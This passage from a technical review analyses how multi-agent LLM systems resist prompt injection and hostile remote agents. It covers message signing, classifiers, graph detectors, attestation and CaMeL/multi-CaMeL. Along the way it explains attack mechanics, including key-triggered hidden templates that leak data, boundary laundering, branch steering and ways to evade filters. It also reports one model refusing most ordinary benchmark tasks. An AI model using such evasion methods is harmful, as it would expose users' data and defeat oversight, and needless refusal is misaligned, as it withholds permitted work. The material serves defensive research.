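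Any detail that appears in both segments makes them easier to match. If the client had added the city to the rewards segment for context, and one request in 50 concerned that city, the match would be unique more than 99% of the time. Removing the customer's name from the hotel segment would make no difference, because the account provider supplies it.

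## Filters, permissions and checks on remote agents

A client's developer can inspect messages between agents for injected instructions. But a hidden template never appears in a message, so the developer has to check the remote agent itself or limit the harm it can do.

### Four defences on one system

Paul and Nandy added four defences to their six-agent system and measured each one alone, then all four together.

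With message signing, each agent attaches a cryptographic signature and a provenance record to every message, listing the agent that wrote it, the task and any earlier contributors. Receivers set aside messages that lack a valid signature. Cleaning at agent boundaries means checking every message's structure and length and running a small classifier that looks for instructions among the data. Role limits, enforced by ordinary code outside the model, give each agent only the tools its job requires. An anomaly detector compares traffic between agents with the expected pattern and flags unusual recipients, volumes, content or sequences.

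The table shows the attack success rate in each of their four categories.

| Defence | Direct injection | Injection through tools | Injection between agents | Cascading through the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Cleaning at boundaries | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
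| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together cut the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The 31.2% is the average over all 14 attack vectors, but the same average with all four defences in place is 3.2%, so the defences may have worked slightly better than reported.

However, Paul and Nandy didn't adapt their attack to these defences. They reused the texts they had refined against the agents' prompts. They acknowledge that an adaptive attacker could do better, and cite a review of 78 studies in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences. The 4.2% success rate is therefore for an attacker who doesn't know about the defences or doesn't respond to them.

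The result for message signing is hard to explain. A signature proves which agent sent a message and that nobody has altered it since. In response poisoning, an agent controlled by the attacker writes the harmful message, and its software signs it as usual. Paul and Nandy write that signing prevents three of the four vectors between agents. They don't include the fourth, in which long replies push the receiver's instructions out of view. That vector succeeded 28% of the time without defences. If signing had no effect on it, the category's average couldn't fall below 7%, even with the other three at zero.

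The attacker in the test may have inserted messages into the channel without a valid key. Signing does stop that, but it is a different attack from planting a document. Alternatively, the receiving agents may have used the provenance records to reject text from outside sources. In that case, checking the records stopped the attacks, and the signatures only protected the records from tampering.

Cleaning had no effect on injection between agents, although it covered every message between them and included a length limit meant for the long-reply attack. Paul and Nandy don't explain why. They put the delay from signing and cleaning at 225 milliseconds for a job with 15 messages, or about 5%. False alarms could be a bigger problem than the delay, because the classifier wrongly flags 2.3% of what it checks. If that rate applies to each message independently, 29% of harmless 15-message jobs would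 have at least one false alarm.

Role limits blocked every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. Many attacks still succeeded because an agent can misuse the tools it is allowed to use. Arif and colleagues' tool allowlist has the same limitation.

Paul and Nandy didn't test an agent with a hidden template, but most of their defences would probably miss one. The trigger key looks harmless to the classifier, and the hidden template never crosses a boundary the classifier checks. The compromised agent signs its reply with a valid key and sends it to the usual recipient. Role limits would still apply, but only to tools whose owners enforce them.

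### Tagging messages

A simpler defence is to tell the receiving model who wrote a message. Lee and Tiwari proposed LLM Tagging, in which software puts the sending agent's name in front of each reply so that the next model can distinguish the reply from the user's words. Tagging alone cut the success rate of their self-copying prompt by only 5%. This didn't surprise them, because models also follow instructions in text they have been told is an email.

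Tagging worked better when combined with other changes to the prompt. When the prompt also included an instruction never to modify the user's instructions, 3% of attacks succeeded. When the developer instead repeated the user's request around the other agents' replies, 16% succeeded. Combining tagging with marking, which inserts a special symbol to separate user text from agent text, stopped every attack.

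Marking alone also stopped every attack at first. Lee and Tiwari then put underscores between the words of their prompt, and 76% of attacks got through. They wrote all their attacks by hand and warn that automatically generated ones could defeat tagging too.

A tag adds only a few tokens, but it identifies just the last sender. If the hotel agent repeats an instruction from a guest review, the tag correctly names the hotel agent but not the review. Messages from a compromised agent also carry correct tags.

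### Reading the whole message graph

A guard model that reads one message at a time can miss a pattern that spans several agents. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that uses all the messages and the links between agents.

After each round of conversation, the detector represents the system as a graph, with a node for each agent and a link for each channel between agents. An embedding model converts each agent's messages into numbers. A graph neural network then updates each agent's numbers using those of the agents that write to it, and estimates the probability that the agent is under attack. If the detector flags an agent, the software cuts that agent's outgoing links before the next round. Researchers train the network on conversations in which they have labelled the attackers.

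In the main tests, agents discussed quiz questions while a few of them spread false answers. Wang and colleagues measured the share of agents whose output was malicious or wrong, so the figure includes ordinary mistakes. The table gives averages over five models on one set of common-sense questions, calculated from the paper's detailed results.

| Topology | First answers | After three rounds, no defence | After three rounds, with G-Safeguard |
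|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 26% | 48% | 29% |
| Tree | 27% | 48% | 31% |
| Star | 28% | 55% | 30% |
| Random | 25% | 54% | 29% |

The detector kept the share close to its starting level, so it stopped most of the spread but did not repair the agents that were bad from the start. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents are already compromised by the time the detector raises an alarm. A detector trained on groups of eight also worked in larger groups without retraining. With 65 agents, it reduced the share from 51% to 12%.

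The detector did worse on attacks that came through tools. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the share of bad outputs was higher with the detector than without it in all four topologies. In the star topology, for example, it was 25% with the detector and 17% without.

Cutting links is also less practical in the travel assistant than in a discussion, where every agent works on the same question and the group can continue without one of them. Cutting off the travel assistant's hotel agent removes the hotels from the answer, and cutting off the client stops everything. The detector also acts only at the end of a round, by which time a hijacked email agent may have sent the stolen data.

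A graph detector reads only the messages agents send each other, so it can't inspect a hidden template. On ordinary requests, a compromised agent's messages can look the same as an honest agent's. Once the trigger key arrives, the detector may catch the attack if the reply is unusual enough, for example because it includes another customer's balance. If the hidden template makes the agent send the data out through a tool and then answer normally, the message graph contains no sign of the theft. A detector that also read the tool logs could find evidence of it, but a remote agent's provider controls those logs.

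G-Safeguard also has to learn from labelled attacks, which few developers have. Newer detectors don't need labels, but researchers sometimes test these detectors under favourable conditions. In *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), the detector always flags the three agents with the highest anomaly scores. This rule would flag three honest agents in a system with no attacker.

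*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 detectors on mistakes that agents made while solving puzzles, with no attacker involved. Each detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random faulty step above a random sound one, so guessing scores 0.5. With full labels, G-Safeguard scored 0.83, while XGBoost, a standard classifier that ignores the graph, scored 0.88. Without labels, only LLM judges were useful. They scored between 0.54 and 0.60 and cost about a hundred times as much to run as conventional detectors.

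Most types of detector missed a mistake that led to others more often than a similar mistake that occurred alone. This suggests that an injection may be hard to stop at the first agent that reads it, although a planted instruction may be easier to spot than a subtle planning error.

### Signatures, versions and attestation

The client can also ask for evidence about the remote agent itself. The table shows how four kinds of check would deal with a hidden template.

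| Check | What it establishes | Hidden template present at approval | Hidden template added later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed agent card | The holder of a certain key published this card | Misses it | Misses it |
| Pinned version | The developer is running the same files as before | Misses it | Catches it, but only in software the developer runs |
| Reading the template | What the template contained at that moment | Probably catches it | Misses it until the next reading |
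| Hardware attestation that covers the template | Which code and template are running | Misses it unless someone has read the template | Catches it |

A2A 1.0 specifies how a provider signs its agent card and how a client checks the signature. *Card Signing*, from the documentation of the agent-building framework AG2, explains that without a signature, someone could replace or alter the card so that the client sends its requests to a different host. AG2 makes both signing and checking optional. Ghumare stresses that the client still has to decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. The owner of a misspelt domain can produce a valid signature for a card with their own key.

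The signature covers only what is on the agent card. Google Cloud lists fields for the agent's version and skills, but none for its system prompt or template. A provider can add a hidden template without changing the card, and the old signature stays valid. The version number doesn't protect against this because the provider writes it, and pinning doesn't help because the client has no copy of a hosted agent.

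*Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) proposes tying an agent's identity to its prompt. The access token carries a checksum, a short code calculated from the agent's prompt, tools and configuration. IETF's *Agentic JWT Protocol* (2025), a draft specification of the same idea, uses SHA-256, so changing one word of the prompt would produce a different checksum. This would expose a rug pull if the checksum is computed by software that can be trusted, but a hostile provider that controls the software could keep sending the checksum of the clean template.

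Hardware attestation makes it much harder for an operator to lie about which program a remote agent is running. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of the processor that even the machine's operator can't read or change. The hardware platform computes a checksum of the program, called a measurement, and signs it with a key that the operator doesn't have. The client then compares the measurement with the one it expects. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that this proves which code is running but doesn't prove that the code is harmless. The measurement is evidence of safety only if someone has audited the source code and can show that it produces the same measurement.

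*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system for agents, which lets a provider prove that it ran a particular guard model. The measured program contains the guard and passes messages to and from the agent, and the signed document also covers the agent's reply. In simulated attacks, the check detected every change to the guard's code, the document or the reply. Most of the delay came from running inside the isolated area, where the agent's replies took 25% to 38% longer. The machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour, but that was still only 19 cents.

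This stops a provider from skipping a filter that it advertises. But Jin and colleagues designed the system to keep the agent's prompt private and outside the measurement, so the measurement would miss a template hidden there. The guard in their test, a version of Llama Guard, caught only 54% of unsafe content. A hostile provider can also practise getting past the guard because its code is public. Jin and colleagues warn providers not to advertise the result as proof of safety.

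Omega, the system presented in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025), attests much more of the agent. It measures the agent's code, its model and any add-ons to the model's weights, and treats prompts as untrusted until it has measured them too. It also checks each tool call and each message to another agent against a written policy that the agent can't change. A survey, *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), describes how agents can use these measurements to check each other before sharing work.

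With Omega, the measurement would change if a provider swapped in a hidden template after approval. A template malicious from the start would still get a valid attestation, because Bodea and colleagues assume that a component behaves properly once it has passed the check. They also exclude physical attacks on the hardware and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing.

Attestation is also difficult for many existing agents. According to *VET Your Agent* (2025), it suits agents that run an open model on their own hardware. For an agent that calls a model company's API, the company would have to change its servers, which is typically infeasible. Jin and colleagues' agent called GPT-5.1 through an API, so the attestation could show which API the program called, but not what ran behind it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026)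 also describes a formal result that a single unverifiable agent in a chain of delegation undermines verification of every agent after it.

The best protection against a hidden template would combine two of these checks. An auditor would read the template and publish its measurement, and the client would accept only an agent that attests to that measurement. The provider could then keep the template secret from its clients. However, Jin and colleagues doubt that agents on different platforms would have an auditor that everyone trusts.

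### Searching for a secret key

If the provider won't show its template to anyone, the client can only send test requests and look at what comes back. Suppose the attacker has picked the trigger key at random from a million equally likely phrases. With 10,000 different phrases, the tester finds the key with probability

$$\frac{10{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = 1\%.$$

A tester would have to try 500,000 phrases for an even chance of finding the key. If the key is instead any two words from a list of 10,000, in order, there are 100 million possibilities, and 10,000 tests have a 0.01% chance of finding it. A tester who tries the right key also has to notice its effect. A printed marker would stand out, but if the hidden template makes the agent send an email, the reply may look normal.

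The tester could put 100 phrases in each request, so 10,000 requests would cover all one million. This works if the hidden template reacts to the key anywhere in a request. An attacker who expects this test could make the template ignore requests that contain long lists of unrelated phrases. A hostile provider could also recognise such requests as tests and answer them honestly.

Searching for a key is necessary only if the hidden template almost never activates without one. If it activated without a key 7% of the time, as it may have on GPT-5-mini, 50 ordinary requests would have a 97% chance of exposing it.

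### Limiting the damage

Since each of these checks can miss an attack, developers also limit what an agent can do after one succeeds. NVIDIA's AI Red Team spent six months attacking agents to find their weaknesses. According to NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, attackers routinely get past instructions in the prompt and models that act as judges. The testers often got an agent to cooperate just by suggesting that they were administrators or were debugging it. The article recommends fixed rules that ordinary code enforces outside the model.

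One such rule is to give an agent narrow credentials. An account agent could receive a token that lets it read one customer's balance for the next five minutes. If a hidden template then instructed it to look up another customer's balance, the database would reject the request even if the model followed the instruction. This guards against the misuse of permitted tools, which role limits miss. It also limits a hijacked agent, since the rule applies whatever the reason for the request.

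*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes such a token, which the user signs and which can expire or be revoked. *AIP* (2026) proposes tokens for chains of agents, where each agent can pass on only part of its own authority. It argues that MCP and A2A offer no way to verify the authority of an agent that delegates a task or to limit the agent that receives it. Narrow tokens require someone to decide in advance what each job needs. They also can't restrain a provider that owns the database, such as an airline that runs its own account agent.

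Developers can also block all outgoing connections except those on a short list. This would stop a reverse shell, or an email to an address the attacker controls. NVIDIA's testers found that this restriction slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable. They still got secrets out through the chat, because the agent could read them. Blocking connections therefore does little against a malicious user, who receives the agent's replies anyway. The article recommends keeping passwords and access keys where the agent can't read them. The client's developer can't impose any of these rules on another company's agent, although a system like Omega could let the developer verify that they are in place.

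Before an irreversible step, such as a payment, the system can ask a person for approval. A2A supports this with a task state in which the remote agent pauses until it receives a credential or an approval. As Ghumare explains, the pause grants no permission by itself, and an approval for one step doesn't cover later ones. Credentials should go straight to the agent that asked for them, because every agent in a chain can read what passes through it.

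Approval protects the user only if they can see what they are approving. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the stolen text lay outside the visible part of the dialog. A compromised agent could also write a misleading explanation of its request, so the client should show the actual recipient, amount and data. The client also has to ask rarely, because a traveller will probably read one payment request per trip but may click through 20 without reading them.

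None of these measures prevents a hostile provider from keeping what the client sends it, so the client can only send less. A hotel agent needs the city and dates to search for rooms, but it doesn't need the traveller's name until they book. If the client withholds the name until then, a provider that stores every search can't tell who is travelling unless it can match the searches with another provider's records. However, with less information, the agent may misunderstand a request or have to ask for more details, and a compromised agent can ask for details it doesn't need.

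## Keeping untrusted data out of an agent's instructions

A filter can stop an injected instruction only if it recognises the instruction. A developer can avoid that problem by keeping outside text away from the model that decides what to do. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) does this for a single agent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that an injection can still take over a group of agents when every agent runs CaMeL, and extended the design to prevent this.

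### CaMeL for one agent

CaMeL uses two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program step by step. The first model, the planner, reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, then writes a short Python program. The planner finishes before any tool runs, so it never reads a web page, an email or a database record. The second model, the quarantined model, reads that outside text but can't call tools. Simon Willison had proposed this division of work in 2023.

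Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a hotel's guest reviews and email the summary to a colleague. The planner writes a program that fetches the reviews, has the quarantined model summarise them, and sends the result to the colleague's address. If a review contains an instruction to forward the user's inbox, the quarantined model may produce a bad summary, but it can only return text. The inbox stays private because no step in the program reads it.

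The interpreter also records where each value came from, so it would mark the summary as derived from guest reviews. Before each tool call, it can check a policy, such as a rule against emailing private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it. Policies are meant to stop attacks that corrupt a value, such as the recipient's address, without changing the steps.

An agent has control-flow integrity if only the user's instruction and other trusted information determine which sequences of tool calls are possible. A tool's result can determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a branch. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) distinguishes this property from data-flow security, which protects the values used in calls and conditions. Separating the planner from the quarantined model provides only control-flow integrity.

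*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows roughly how much the first property achieves. It sorts 144 pairings of a user's task with an attack, all from the banking part of AgentDojo, a widely used prompt injection benchmark. In 97 pairings, the attack needs a tool call or file read that would never appear in a program written for the user's task, so writing the program first normally stops it. In the other 47, a legitimate program could also serve the attacker.

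One of the 97 tasks was an exception. A user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and CaMeL's planner wrote a program with an option for each tool, so the file's contents could determine which tool the program used. With policies switched off, the attack succeeded in two runs of this task.

### How an instruction gets past three protected agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a client directs a database agent and a notification agent. All three run CaMeL with GPT-5.2 as both models and no policies. The user asks for a summary of all job applicants to go to Julie on Slack. The attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' data to an outside address. In simplified form, the client's program is:

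```
info = database_agent("Fetch the details of every applicant.")
summary = quarantined_model("Shorten this text: " + info)
notification_agent("Post this to Julie on Slack: " + summary)
```

In the first line, the database agent's planner receives only the client's sentence and writes a single database query. The rows, including the planted instruction, come back to the client as a value. Neither planner reads that value, so the injection changes neither program. In the second line, the quarantined model shortens the text, but the instruction remains in it.

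The third line joins the summary to the client's sentence and sends the result as one string. The notification agent treats whatever the client sends as its user's request, so its planner reads the whole string. The planner would otherwise write one step, which posts the summary to Julie, but the injection makes it add a second step that emails the same data to the attacker.

This is boundary laundering, and it happened while every agent followed its own plan. The client's interpreter had recorded that the summary came from the database, but the notification agent received only the text. In OMNI-LEAK, Naik and colleagues' attack on a similar system, the client's model read the planted text and could have rejected it. In CaMeL, the client's planner has no chance to do so because it never reads the data it passes on.

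Peters-Gill and colleagues give no success rate for this demonstration, but one success is enough to show that protecting each agent does not always protect the system.

Protecting agents individually does stop some attacks on groups. OMNI-LEAK needs the database agent to respond to a planted record by querying a private table, and CaMeL's planner can't add that query because it never reads the record. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran the attack five times against agents running CaMeL. It never succeeded, and the agents still answered all the ordinary questions correctly. Five trials show very little, though, because GPT-4.1 without CaMeL leaked only about once in 20 queries when the attacker knew the database's layout. At that rate, five trials would produce no leak 77% of the time. The planner's lack of access to the record is a much stronger reason than the trials to think CaMeL stops this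 attack.

### The theorem

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that the problem is general among tree-shaped systems, where every agent except the client has exactly one parent, which calls it like a tool. Any such system with at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity as a whole, even if each agent has it.

The proof needs two assumptions about how flexible the agents are:

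- For any agent and any of its tools, some request makes the agent call that tool and return the result.
- For any agent, any two of its tools and any input to the first, some request makes the agent call the first with that input and then use the result in a call to the second. A remote agent counts as a tool here, and the two tools may be the same one.

An agent with an untrusted tool, such as a hotel agent that reads guest reviews, may have another agent below it. If so, by the second assumption, some request makes it read the reviews and then write the lower agent's instructions from them. If not, it has a parent, the client, and some request makes the client ask the hotel agent for reviews and then call it again with a question based on its reply, such as one about rooms in a district that a reviewer recommends. The hotel agent's second set of instructions then contains a stranger's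 text. At least one of these cases must apply in a tree of two or more agents, so even a client with a single remote agent is at risk.

The theorem shows only that at least one request is exploitable. Answering a user who asks which department Mark works in takes one call to one agent, and the reply doesn't have to enter any agent's instructions. The theorem also doesn't give an attack success rate, because a planner that reads an injected instruction may still ignore it.

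The theorem no longer applies if a developer breaks one of its assumptions. For example, if the account agent accepts only an account number, instructions in a guest review can't reach it. But the account agent then works like an ordinary tool, and the client can't ask it for anything its developer didn't foresee.

### Separating instructions from data between agents

The extension, multi-CaMeL, splits each call to another agent into two arguments. The message holds instructions in plain language, which the receiving planner reads. The variables hold named values, which that planner doesn't read. In the example above, the last line of the client's program would become:

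```
notification_agent(
    message="Post the attached summary to Julie on Slack.",
    variables={"summary": summary})
```

The notification agent's planner writes a program that fetches the summary with a tool called get_variable and posts it. If the summary contains the attacker's instruction, Julie receives the instruction as part of the text, but no planner reads it.

The client's planner has instructions to use the two arguments this way, but the guarantee holds even if it doesn't follow them, because the interpreter enforces a rule that the message must not depend on any tool's output. Since get_variable is itself a tool, the receiving agent can't put the value into a message to a third agent either. The user's request determines the client's program, which determines every message the client sends. Each message determines the receiving agent's program in the same way, and this repeats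 for every later agent, so no planner's instructions contain outside text.

A second rule requires each value to keep its record of origin when it passes between agents. Policies need this rule, although control-flow integrity doesn't. With it, a developer could forbid the notification agent from emailing anything that came from the applicants' table, no matter how many agents had handled it.

The rule for messages also covers trusted tools, which makes some ordinary requests awkward. If the account agent finds that the traveller has gold status, the client can't write a message asking for hotels with gold benefits. It has to attach the status as a variable, or prepare one message for each status level and have the result determine which one is sent.

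### Tests on MultiAgentDojo

To test the design, Peters-Gill and colleagues turned AgentDojo into a multi-agent benchmark called MultiAgentDojo. They divided the tools in each of its four parts among two to four remote agents and added a client. This barely changed the difficulty of ordinary tasks. Undefended systems completed 71.7% of them on average, compared with 71.0% in the original. The researchers then paired every task with every attack goal in the same part of the benchmark and ran all 949 resulting instances for each model and configuration, again without policies. The table gives the attack success rates.

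| Model in every agent | Undefended | Each agent runs CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Individual CaMeL therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The remaining 0.2% is about nine successful attacks in 4,745 trials, all of which were boundary laundering. The danger is probably greater than this rate suggests, because MultiAgentDojo reuses attack goals designed for single agents. An attacker who knew that each agent ran CaMeL would look for requests in which the client pastes one agent's reply into another's instructions.

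The low rates for undefended models are also hard to interpret. Flash Lite completed only 28% of ordinary tasks, and whatever caused those failures may also have kept it from carrying out many of the attacks. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks, and it couldn't be hijacked during tasks it refused to start.

GPT-5.5's score of zero doesn't prove that it is robust. Zero successes in 949 trials is consistent with a true attack success rate of up to 0.4%, and that range applies only to attacks like those in the benchmark. An attacker who adapts can do better. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) notes that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attack system, consistently got round GPT-5.5's defences. In Gray Swan's contest, where people could revise their attacks, Dziemian and colleagues found that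 no model withstood every attempt. By contrast, Multi-CaMeL's zeros are supported by an argument that doesn't depend on the wording of the attack.

One successful attack shows how boundary laundering occurs. A user asked for feedback on two websites and a Slack message to each owner, Dora and Eve. With individual CaMeL and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the client pasted the full text of Dora's page into its instructions to the Slack agent and labelled it feedback. The page contained an order to send a link to someone called Alice, and the Slack agent did so before messaging Dora. The same thing happened with Eve's page. The Slack agent reported both links to the client, but the client's program ignored the reports and told the user only about the feedback.

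Peters-Gill and colleagues compare this with a multi-CaMeL run of the same task that resisted the injection, although that run had a different attack goal. They count the task as completed, but the planner had written the feedback into the program before any agent opened the websites, so it had no information about the "clean design" it praised Dora for. The only website text that reached the Slack agent was Dora's email address. The planner could have had the quarantined model write real feedback, but the protocol didn't require this.

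### The cost in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured the loss in task completion on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which a client and four remote agents answer questions about industrial equipment. They excluded 29 of its 141 tasks because the necessary data didn't exist. The table shows the share of the remaining 112 tasks that each system completed, as judged by an LLM.

| Model in every agent | Undefended | Each agent runs CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL |
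|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

On average, individual CaMeL lowered scores by 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered them by another 3.2. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the total loss modest for the strongest models. That fits GPT-5.5, which lost 8 points, but Claude Fable 5 lost more than 20. They also note that the margins of error for individual CaMeL and multi-CaMeL overlap for every model, but this doesn't rule out a real difference, and GPT-4.1's further drop of 16 points under multi-CaMeL is unlikely to be due to chance.

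Multi-CaMeL lowered scores more on MultiAgentDojo's ordinary tasks. GPT-5.5's score fell from 86.6% to 66.0%, and GPT-4.1's from 78.4% to 24.7%. Claude Fable 5's score fell only about 7 points on the tasks it didn't refuse.

Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that gets an unexpected result can call another tool, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already contains that step. In several AssetOpsBench runs, a remote agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. The client's program then treated this as the data it had requested.

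The planner also needs each tool's output format in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added a full description of it to every tool. Someone who controls all the tools can do this once. But a client that calls other companies' agents through A2A often gets prose back and would need the quarantined model to extract the values.

None of these figures includes the drop in task completion that policies can cause. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as maintaining comparable task performance, but Garby and colleagues found that policies lowered it when they reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Adding policies reduced the number of completed runs, out of 48, from 32 to 18 with one model and from 34 to 18 with another.

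Policies can block even more calls in a star. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated label creep, in which the sensitive label spreads to everything the data contributes to, so policies may block more and more calls. With five working agents and 4 sensitive calls out of 20, a star marked about 5 percentage points more of the calls than a system in which agents passed data directly to whichever agent needed it. In the simulation, an agent stays marked once it has handled sensitive data, and in a star the hub soon handles some. The effect should be smaller in CaMeL, which marks individual values rather than whole agents.

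Another design, *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), lets the agent change its plan as it goes. The main agent gives each tool call to a worker agent with a separate context, which returns only values in a fixed format. This isolation alone reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.19%, and further checks reduced it to 0.78%. The system completed 64.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 63.5% for an undefended agent. But the main agent reads the returned values, so the design lacks CaMeL's guarantee.

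### What control-flow integrity leaves open

An attacker who can't add a step may still influence which of the planned steps run. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a web browser. The programs for these agents need many branches, including one that closes any cookie notice. An attacker can draw a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The quarantined model returns its location, the program clicks on it as planned, and the browser opens the attacker's site.

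Multi-CaMeL permits branch steering too. If the travel assistant's program books the user's second-choice hotel whenever the first is full, a false report that the first hotel is full will send the booking to the second. The attack works only if the program contains a branch useful to the attacker, but branches like this one are common.

The interpreter can also lose track of where a value came from. Garby and colleagues give an example that works like this:

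```
rich = True
poor = True
if balance > 10000: poor = False
if poor: rich = False
```

Afterwards, `rich` is true only if the balance is above 10,000. CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when a line that changes it runs under a secret condition. If the balance is above 10,000, the line that changes `rich` never runs, so `rich` stays unmarked and the program may email it to anyone. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits this gap, so a message could depend on a tool's output without the interpreter detecting it. However, the planner would have to write such code by accident, and each use reveals only one yes-or-no fact.

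Another flaw, which Garby and colleagues mention in a footnote, could matter more. When a program inserts an untrusted value into a string, CaMeL's interpreter treats the result as trusted. The client passed on the applicants' data and Dora's web page by inserting them into strings. Peters-Gill and colleagues don't discuss this flaw. They may have fixed it when they extended the interpreter, or their planners may have used the variables so consistently that it never mattered. If the flaw remains, the rule for messages could fail in the situation it was written for.

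Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL's retry loop leaks information. The loop sits outside the interpreter and restarts a failed program, so an attacker can learn one fact per attempt from whether a policy blocked that attempt. Multi-CaMeL avoids this leak by not retrying.

Their own system, LLMbda, is a small programming language for agents with a stronger guarantee than control-flow integrity. Roughly, changing the untrusted inputs must not change the trusted results, except by affecting whether the program finishes. Because models are random, they state this in terms of probabilities. Let $\mu(x)$ and $\nu(x)$ be the probabilities of a trusted result $x$ under two versions of the untrusted input. The guarantee requires some $\omega$ such that

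$$\mu(x) \le \omega(x), \qquad \nu(x) \le \omega(x) \quad \text{for every } x, \qquad \sum_x \omega(x) \le 1.$$

Suppose that with a clean database, a program posts to Julie 60% of the time, reports an error 30% of the time and otherwise never finishes. With a planted record, it posts 50% of the time and reports an error 40% of the time. The guarantee allows this change because the higher probabilities for each result, 60% for posting and 40% for an error, add up to no more than 100%. If the planted record changed the probabilities to 30% and 60%, the higher ones would add up to 120%, which the guarantee rules out. For programs that always finish, the two sets of probabilities must be identical.

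LLMbda achieves this by applying a condition's label to everything that happens inside its branches. If the program makes a payment because of an untrusted value, the payment inherits the untrusted label, and the payment tool can refuse it. Garby and colleagues proved the guarantee in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and their proof covers the interpreter that calls the model. The guarantee still depends on the tools' developers labelling data correctly and adding the checks.

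Useful agents sometimes have to act on untrusted data, so the language also lets a program explicitly relabel a value as trusted. On the banking tasks, an agent with this ability completed 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A real bill and a forged one in that file have the same record of origin. When Garby and colleagues removed the ability to relabel, they blocked the attack but also made the task impossible.

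Multi-CaMeL's guarantee covers only trees of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues think it could extend to directed graphs without cycles if an agent's memory is cleared for each new parent, because memories of earlier calls may contain outside text. Systems with shared memory or loops may have no clear boundary for enforcing the rules. For such cases, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes SafeFlow, which carries risk labels through a graph of tasks, messages, tool events and agent states.

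Decentralised systems are even harder to defend because no client oversees the whole system. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* reports that one malicious agent could make up to 100% of tasks fail. Its defence is a signed record of every action, which is read by an auditor that is partly an LLM. The auditor identified the attack and the responsible agent in 98% of cases, but only after the harm was done.

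### Multi-CaMeL against a compromised agent

Multi-CaMeL protects honest agents from what they read. It assumes that every agent runs the interpreter and that each planner's prompt is trustworthy. A compromised agent can break either assumption.

In the conjunctive attack, the trigger key comes from the user, so the client is allowed to put it in a message. The hidden template is in the instructions that the account agent's planner trusts. The planner reads both and may write a program that includes the attacker's step, which the interpreter then runs as written. A policy could still stop that step, for instance by limiting lookups to the current customer, but only if the attacker can't change the policy.

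A hostile provider can run its agent without the interpreter. It can read every variable the client sends, because only the provider's own software hides them from the planner. It can also return values with a false record of origin. Hardware attestation could show the client that a remote agent runs the right interpreter, but it would also have to cover the agent's prompt.

A client that runs CaMeL still gets some protection, whatever the remote agents do, because it can treat every reply as untrusted data. A hostile hotel agent might reply with a false error or ask for the customer's loyalty number, but the client's planner never reads the reply, so the hotel agent can't add a call to the account agent. Multi-CaMeL's rule also bars the client from copying the reply into another agent's instructions. The client can attach the reply as a variable, but the receiving agent then needs its own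 interpreter to handle it safely.

This protection has a gap where the client chooses its agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues treat tool descriptions as trusted, and the planner has to read them to write its program. If a provider's agent card supplies the description, an instruction in that card reaches the planner directly.

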